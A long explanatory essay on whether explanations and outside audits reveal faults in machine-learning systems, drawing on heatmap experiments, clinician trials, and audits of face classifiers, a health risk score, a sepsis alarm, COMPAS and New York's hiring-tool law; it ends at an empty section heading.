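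The researchers created faults of this kind on purpose. In a set of hand X-rays, which doctors use to estimate how mature a child's bones are, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images learned to treat the tag as a sign of youth. To confirm this, they added the tag to other images and counted how often the model switched to the pre-puberty category. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10%. They made other faulty models with a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of a tag, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

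They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output. Concept scores estimate how much a model's output depends on an idea the user names, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the output.

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps for a faulty model highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight it for models that did not rely on it, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that a sound model was faulty. Heatmaps and concept scores were both poor at detecting the blurred-background fault, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

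The engineer's problem is harder, because she may have only ordinary images without a tag. On those, three of the four heatmap methods produced fairly different heatmaps for faulty and sound models, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, where 1 means identical. But the engineer has only the faulty model, so she can't make this comparison. Adebayo and colleagues report that none of the methods could conclusively reveal a fault that the user didn't already suspect.

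They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were as follows.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
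|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations helped somewhat. Among people who had no warning, each kind lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. The training images also lowered the rating of the sound model, so they may simply have made people more cautious. Only people who had a warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model.

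Even that success is weak evidence that explanations help to discover faults, because somebody has to think of a tag before getting a concept score for it. Once she has thought of it, she can paste the tag onto some images and see whether the answers change. The researchers themselves confirmed the fault this way, and the test needs only black-box access.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. So part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. A score can establish that an explanation contains evidence of a fault, but someone still has to notice and interpret that evidence.

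Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction.

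The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

Without any help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points.

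| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy substantially, and on these averages the heatmaps recovered at most about two points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so it may be due to chance. Heatmaps might recover more than half of the lost accuracy, or they might make things slightly worse. A hospital that relied on them to protect patients from a biased model would therefore be relying on a benefit that this trial failed to confirm.

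What interests me about this result for the detection question would be easy to miss: the heatmaps did contain the evidence.

A model that diagnoses pneumonia from bones is plainly faulty, but some clinicians who saw the highlighted bones still accepted its diagnosis. Many of them may not have known to look for faults, since Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants weren't aware that models could be systematically biased. Training might therefore help, as might explanations in words instead of pictures.

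An auditor could have found this bias without heatmaps by comparing the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for patients over and under 80. She would have seen far too many false alarms among the older patients. A doctor seeing a single patient can't make that comparison, but she is the last person who can stop a wrong diagnosis, so it matters that the heatmaps gave her so little protection.

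Heatmaps come from a separate method and may misrepresent the model, so people might do better when they can see the calculation itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone received predictions from models that worked identically. The researchers varied only the number of facts the model used and whether participants could see how it worked.

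People who saw a clear model that used few facts were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake than people who saw only a black box, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. They saw the model's real calculation, so inaccurate explanations can't be the reason.

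This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a loan officer to catch a model's errors by reading its formula, but a weaker objection to giving the formula to an auditor. The participants were checking individual predictions, whereas an auditor can spend weeks on one model and knows which facts the law forbids it to use. She might overlook a strange price or diagnosis and still notice that address appears in the formula. None of these experiments tested professional auditors with that much time.

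Explanations have done somewhat better in other studies, depending on what the researchers measured. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the extra gain from the heatmap could easily be due to chance.

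In another of the eight studies, researchers randomly gave each of 118 people without medical expertise one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations produced better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than the other two. But trust is a poor measure of whether explanations expose faults, because someone who trusts a faulty model more is less likely to question it.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports a clearer benefit. It studied ordinary people's understanding of radiology reports. When both the person and the model were wrong, seeing the explanation for the model's prediction shifted people's judgements towards the right answer. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning, which is useful even if they never work out what is wrong with the model.

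Explanation tools might work better on credit models than on X-ray models, since a loan form has a limited number of fields with familiar meanings. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested such tools on credit models. They found that some tools could identify facts that drove a model's decisions, but that quality varied and no tool was best at every task. This fits the theorem and experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, which give lenders good reason to test an explanation tool before sending its results to applicants.

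Most of the experiments with people date from 2023 or earlier, and the tools have changed since then. But Buijsman (2026) still found little benefit from the current ones. Goyal and colleagues add better evidence about access, but they didn't test whether people make good use of what they see.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, so it needs no separate explanation. Rudin objects that an explanation of a black box can't match the model completely. If it did, it would be an equivalent model that people could understand, and a lender could use it in place of the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and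 a loan applicant can't know whether hers is one of them.

Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin thinks that simple models often predict as well as complex ones on data such as credit records, in which each column already means something. She accepts that a good interpretable model can be harder to build, and thinks that companies have too little reason to try, partly because they can charge for a secret formula.

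*AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), from the business school INSEAD, supports her on accuracy. It reports a comparison of many kinds of model on nearly 100 datasets, in which a more explainable model could replace a less explainable one about 70% of the time without any loss of accuracy. It also describes a 2019 case in which Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit. Company representatives reportedly told her that they didn't know why, but that they weren't discriminating and it was "just the algorithm."

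The 70% figure is encouraging, but a lender can't learn from it how much accuracy the more explainable models lost in the other 30% of cases. The loss might be a fraction of a point or enough to make the model useless. A model can also be more explainable than a deep neural network and still not be clear enough for an applicant to follow.

A lender can test whether its own data belong to the 70% by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing them on loans that neither has seen. Suppose the complex model correctly predicts the result of 8,900 out of 10,000 such loans, and the readable one 8,880. The lender would then have to defend keeping its reasons obscure for the sake of 20 more correct predictions. If the readable model got only 8,500 right, the lender would have a much better case for using the complex one, since the 400 extra mistakes would include loans to people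 who couldn't repay them.

A regulator could ask for this comparison before approving an opaque model. It would cost little, because the lender already has the data. But she would need to check that the lender had seriously tried to build the readable model, because a lender that wanted to keep its opaque model could easily build a bad alternative and report that it had failed. To guard against this, she could let an outside team try to build a better readable model from the same data.

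The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a readable model won't make loan officers good at finding its faults. It is more useful to people who have time to study it and to applicants. An auditor who reads the formula can find the address rule without having to suspect it first. A lender that refuses an applicant can tell her exactly which entries lowered her score and by how much, without relying on a second program whose explanation may be wrong.

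## Audits of working systems from outside

The researchers who ran these experiments mostly built the faults themselves, so they knew what there was to find. Someone auditing a product already on sale doesn't know whether it has a fault, and the company may not help. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that regulators may get partial or full access to a system's internals, while outside researchers typically get only black-box access. Outsiders have still found serious faults in software that classifies faces, a score that selects patients for extra care and a sepsis alarm. They have also argued for a decade about a tool that predicts crime.

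### Face classifiers

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, each offered a service that classified people in photographs as male or female. The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing tests for this task. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the three services through their public interfaces. They could see the answers but not the models, and the companies didn't disclose the training data.

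Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then compared the percentage of faces that each service got wrong.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
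|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised its service as about 94% accurate, although it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Chance doesn't explain gaps this large. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error for IBM's 34.7% error rate on this group is roughly 6 percentage points.

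The gaps might have come from the photographs, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within the South African parliament, whose members vary most in skin type. Microsoft's service misclassified no men or lighter-skinned women there, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The parliament had fewer than 30 lighter-skinned women, so the absence of errors for them means little by itself. The comparison with nearly 200 darker-skinned men is much stronger evidence.

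Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish why the services failed. They suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training data. An outside auditor would have to vary one factor at a time to separate these explanations, for instance by editing only the skin tone in a set of portraits.

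The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each service's error rates for its worst and best groups.

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
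| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not in the first audit) | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not in the first audit) | not tested | 31.4 |

On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the August audit. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted them all. Neither figure is false, but the auditors' is more relevant to a customer who acts on every answer.

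According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the follow-up doesn't prove that publicity made the three companies improve. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as much. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, so the audit probably had at least some influence on them. The evidence is weaker for Megvii, which improved a great deal but said very little about the audit, at least in English.

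The companies repaired the services without the auditors learning the cause. IBM and Microsoft attributed their improvements largely to better training data, which outsiders couldn't check. Auditors and developers could divide the work this way, with outsiders proving that there is a fault and people with access to the system finding out why, provided the developers want to investigate.

The repairs may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a later audit that used photographs of celebrities. By then Microsoft and Amazon had both been through a public audit of gender classification, and their error rates differed least between groups on that task. When their services guessed people's ages, the error rates for the best and worst groups differed by about 29 percentage points. Age may be harder to guess, but a company that knows what auditors will test has an obvious reason to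 work on that first.

A good result on classifying gender is also weak evidence of how well a system matches faces, which is what police forces mostly use this technology for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 algorithms, representing most of the industry, could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

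*Saving Face* also argues that gender classification can harm people even when it is correct, and that auditing outcomes is not enough. A service with no errors would pass the 2017 test, but its makers would still have to justify sorting strangers by sex. In 2020, after large protests over racism in the United States, IBM left the facial-recognition market and Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft had nearly closed its gap by then but still said it wouldn't sell to the police until there was a federal law.

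### A health score with the wrong target

American health systems use commercial scores to decide which patients with complicated illnesses should enter programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The system referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their doctors, who could recommend them for it.

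These researchers had a different kind of access than Buolamwini and Gebru did. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, their dataset contained the algorithm's predictions, the data that went into it, the quantity it was trained to predict and what later happened to the patients. The slides describe this as a rare opportunity. The researchers did not have to submit invented patients to the algorithm or read the model's weights.

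Researchers compared Black and white patients who had received the same risk score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and that among those rated very high-risk, the Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses.

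The researchers then calculated what would happen if the disparity disappeared. The calculation, as described in NIHCM's *Research Insights*, replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the next patient of either race was equally ill. Black patients would then receive 465 of every 1,000 automatic places, up from 177.

The cause was that the company had trained its algorithm to predict what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose a white man and a Black woman both have diabetes and heart disease, and next year his care will cost $10,000 and hers $8,000 because she sees specialists less often. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give him the higher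 score.

To find the racial bias in this algorithm, somebody had to know that its score predicted cost, notice that the health system was using it to measure need, and have separate data on how ill the patients were. An engineer who examined the algorithm for bias could easily have missed it, because the model predicted costs from medical records reasonably accurately. The company's own accuracy tests wouldn't have revealed it either, if they compared predicted costs with real ones.

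This case is strong evidence that outsiders can find a serious fault, and even its cause, without a model's internal reasons. It is weaker evidence that black-box access alone is enough for an audit. If the researchers had only been able to submit patients' records and see the scores, without knowing the model's target or anything about the patients' health, they would have learned how each entry changed the score but not that the score measured the wrong thing.

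The repair also involved changing what the algorithm predicted. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, training it to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. The researchers measured bias by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The 84% therefore measures a change in the scores, not how many more Black patients later joined a programme or whether it helped them.

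The comparison of illnesses relies on diagnoses in medical records, and people who see doctors less often have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed. If the Black patients saw doctors less often, the real disparity was larger than the one in the study. A comparison of averages can also miss a mistake in a particular patient's record.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score and alerts staff if the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although Epic kept the formula secret and hardly anyone outside the company had checked it.

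In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the scores it had produced with what happened to the patients. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC, the measure Goyal and colleagues used for their probe, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing would score 0.5.

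At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 of the stays. It caught 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or two in three. Only about one alert in eight was correct, and in most of those cases doctors were already treating the patient. The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Other hospitals then ran similar tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results for this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model could therefore match Epic's figure at some hospitals, but a hospital could not know whether it would be one of them without testing the model on its own patients.

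Outcome records alone could show that Epic's sepsis model did badly at Michigan, but explaining why took some knowledge of its design. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives three likely causes. First, the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected suspicions the doctors already had. Second, Epic had not judged the model against a clinical definition of sepsis. Third, what the model had learned didn't carry over well to other hospitals.

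Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these criticisms, and hospitals can now adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Both versions ran on the same patients, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range over four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
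| Share of alerts that were right, if the threshold catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site and every threshold, though it is harder to follow. It uses boosted trees, while the first was a form of logistic regression, whose weights a person could read. Using a readable kind of formula did not protect patients while the formula stayed secret and few people tested it. Hospitals choosing between the two versions have good reason to go by the results.

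Good average results can hide differences between hospitals and the effect of excluding some patients. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also left out scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis. If the alarm catches 60% of the other 70%, it gives a usable warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

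The definition of sepsis also limits what this audit could find. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the audit counted the patient as not having sepsis and the lack of an alert as correct. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make the alert look correct. The researchers think this second problem was small, because the number of sepsis cases did not change after the new model was introduced. Fixing the first problem would require doctors to review a sample of the untreated patients' files.

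It is unclear whether the 2021 audit caused the redesign. Epic had a commercial reason to respond, since hospitals could read the results and switch the alarm off. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, nearly three years after a better version came out, and no regulator had made them stop.

### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, formerly called Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had faced new charges within two years of being scored. The journalists had only these records and couldn't submit a made-up defendant to see what score he would get.

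Among defendants who were not charged again, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who were charged again, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

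Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same thing for both races. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to face new charges, so a judge who saw a high score had about equally good reason for concern in either case. Both sides used the same data and calculated their figures correctly.

Suppose a tool flags defendants as risky in two groups of 1,000, and the police will rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags will be rearrested.

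| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Not arrested again, in total | 500 | 700 |
| Share of these whom the tool wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

By Northpointe's measure this tool is perfectly fair, and by ProPublica's it is badly unfair. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the conflict is built into the arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who will be arrested again, v the share of flagged people who will be, and c the share of future arrests that the tool catches. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is then

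p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

Suppose a tool's high-risk labels prove correct equally often for two groups, and it flags the same share of those who go on to face new charges in each. If one group faces new charges at a higher rate, the tool must also wrongly flag a different share of people in each group who face none, unless it never wrongly flags anyone. In Broward County, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants faced new charges, so no tool with ordinary accuracy could have equalised all three measures.

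Both sides agreed on what the tool did, so disclosing the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute. They disagreed about which kind of error matters most, which is a question of justification. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that an audit needs a clear standard before it starts, since two analyses of the same data can otherwise reach opposite findings. I think it matters more who sets the standard, because a company that sets its own will presumably choose one it passes.

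The secrecy did matter to another part of the argument. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records. Cynthia Rudin, the advocate of interpretable models, and two co-authors later tried to reconstruct the formula from the same data, and argued that ProPublica had made a wrong assumption about age.

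Suppose the formula adds far more points for being 20 than for being 30, but hardly distinguishes between 40 and 50. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average. An analyst who doesn't account for the steep drop in points among young adults will find points that the analysis can't explain, disproportionately for Black defendants, and may attribute them to race. When Rudin and her co-authors accounted for the drop, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

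Their reconstruction was incomplete too, because they lacked many of the defendants' answers to the tool's questionnaire. The company objected that outsiders had misdescribed its inputs, and that most of the 137 questions don't affect the risk scores. Outsiders couldn't check that either. With black-box access, a researcher could have changed the age in one defendant's file from 30 to 20 and seen how the score changed. Without it, researchers had to rely on records of past decisions, which rarely contain two people who are alike in everything but age, so the argument about one curve went on for years.

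COMPAS is therefore evidence for both sides of the question. Journalists with no access to the system measured its errors well enough that its maker had to dispute what the errors meant. But they could not reliably say what produced the errors, which someone with the formula could have worked out in an afternoon. Two months after their article appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court still ruled in the Loomis case that judges could go on considering COMPAS scores.

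### New York's compulsory audits

All of these audits were done by choice, but New York City has tried to make such audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

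The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 200 out of 1,000 men and 120 out of 800 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them.

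An auditor can calculate all of this from past decisions, without access to the model, but the ratio detects only one kind of fault. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would get a nearly perfect ratio, although it would be useless. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because the ratio doesn't account for qualifications. The law also leaves out age and disability. Kyle Behm, whose personality test came back "red", would have learned nothing from an impact ratio, since such an audit would not have counted people with bipolar disorder as a group.

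The law also sets no pass mark. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, but an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The city leaves any consequences to applicants, lawyers and the press, who can act only if they can find the published audits.

Job applicants mostly can't find audits of the automated tools employers use in hiring. In 2024 Lucas Wright and co-authors reported a search in which 155 student investigators looked through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not use such a tool. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and it leaves each employer to decide whether its own tool counts. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer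 has no tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints, of which it had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about such tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 cases among the same companies.

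Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected candidates usually don't know that a program was involved. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year could cost an employer around half a million dollars. But an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to fear the fines, while publishing a poor impact ratio would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

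In Bovens's terms, the law created an obligation to give an account but no forum that reliably asked for one. *Gender Shades* had no legal force, but it had something like a forum. The auditors named three competing companies, newspapers repeated the figures, and each company's customers could see that a rival had done better. This put pressure on the companies that an unread audit on a careers page does not.

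The city could learn much more from a public register of audits than from more access to the hiring tools. It could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it does, to file the audit in the register. The agency could then see when an audit was missing and ask the employer why, without waiting for a complaint.

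## Cases in which a system was opened for inspection

A public register would list who had audited a hiring tool, but the audits would cover only the tool's outputs. In a few cases, people have examined how a system works internally, or how a readable model trained on the same records does. These cases can show whether inspection finds faults that testing misses, and whether better testing would have found them anyway.

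### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

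The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

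If the networks had been tested on more records, this error would have improved their scores. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The records show only the 5% rate because these patients received intensive care. On these patients, a model that predicts a 5% risk has a mean squared error of 0.0475, while a model that predicts a 20% risk has an error of 0.07. The dangerous model scores better, and it would do so at any hospital that treats asthma patients the same way.

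This is a difficult case for London's argument that a good track record can replace an explanation. His answer is a prospective trial, which the project hoped to run. But a trial could measure asthma patients' risk at home only if doctors sent them home and counted the deaths. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. A safer trial would let doctors overrule the model, and somebody might then notice that they kept doing so for asthma patients.

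A tester could probably have caught the error with less effort. The 2015 data recorded 46 facts about each patient. With black-box access, she could change one fact at a time in a sample of records, note whether the predicted risk rose or fell, and show the results to a doctor. She wouldn't need to suspect asthma beforehand, but the doctor would need to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues don't describe such a test. The rule-based system had learned the asthma rule, and they infer from this that the networks must have learned it too.

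The researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because nobody knew what other mistakes they had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

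Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model that didn't sacrifice accuracy. It calculates a patient's risk by adding the contributions of each fact about the patient and of ten pairs of facts. A doctor can see each contribution on a graph. On 4,352 test patients, the model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees.

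The graphs showed the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that early, aggressive treatment was the reason here too. The graph for heart rate had an odd flat stretch, which exposed a problem few testers would have thought to look for. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded them all as zero, meaning normal.

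Finding a strange effect doesn't settle how to correct it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthma patients an average risk, though it says their risk should arguably be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses setting the asthma term to zero, or adding a missing fact to the data and retraining the model. An edited model will probably score worse on the old records, so whoever edits it has to trust medical knowledge over that score.

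Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original, unedited model correct for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. As with the health score that predicted cost, the fault was a mismatch between the prediction and its use, and the model's graphs couldn't show what a hospital would use it for.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

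Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their neural networks could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

The published studies used X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, using 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 of patients with it from an online collection, which included many pictures cropped from scientific articles. A network could therefore score well by recognising where a picture came from, without detecting the disease.

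The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first collection. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the complexity of the original networks didn't cause it.

An ordinary test at other hospitals was therefore enough to show that something was wrong. To find out what, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps of the X-rays. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the edges of the picture and, frequently, the small markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

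The researchers then moved the marker from a COVID-19 picture onto one without COVID-19, and the predicted odds of the disease rose about a millionfold. The opposite swap divided the odds by roughly 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as much effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients with COVID-19 had usually been positioned that way.

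The heatmaps suggested what to test, and the swaps, which need only black-box access, showed that the markers affected the system's output. This is a better result for heatmaps than Adebayo and colleagues found. But unlike a doctor looking at one heatmap, DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut, knew how the two sources differed and had time to investigate.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals may miss shortcuts that work everywhere. If men made up 60% of patients with COVID-19 and 40% of other patients at each of two hospitals, a network that recognised only a patient's sex would have an AUROC of 0.60 at both, without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from new hospitals. They conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such systems.

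That conclusion goes a little too far. A tester who suspected this shortcut could compare men only with men and women only with women, and the network's score would drop to 0.50. She can't control for a shortcut that nobody has thought of, but heatmaps could give her ideas.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in data before they train a system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called "detectives", that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 pictures from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The method detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

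Such checks could have saved a lot of work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from one year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason. It adds that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, which makes sense if the new images come from the same mismatched sources.

### New York's DNA software

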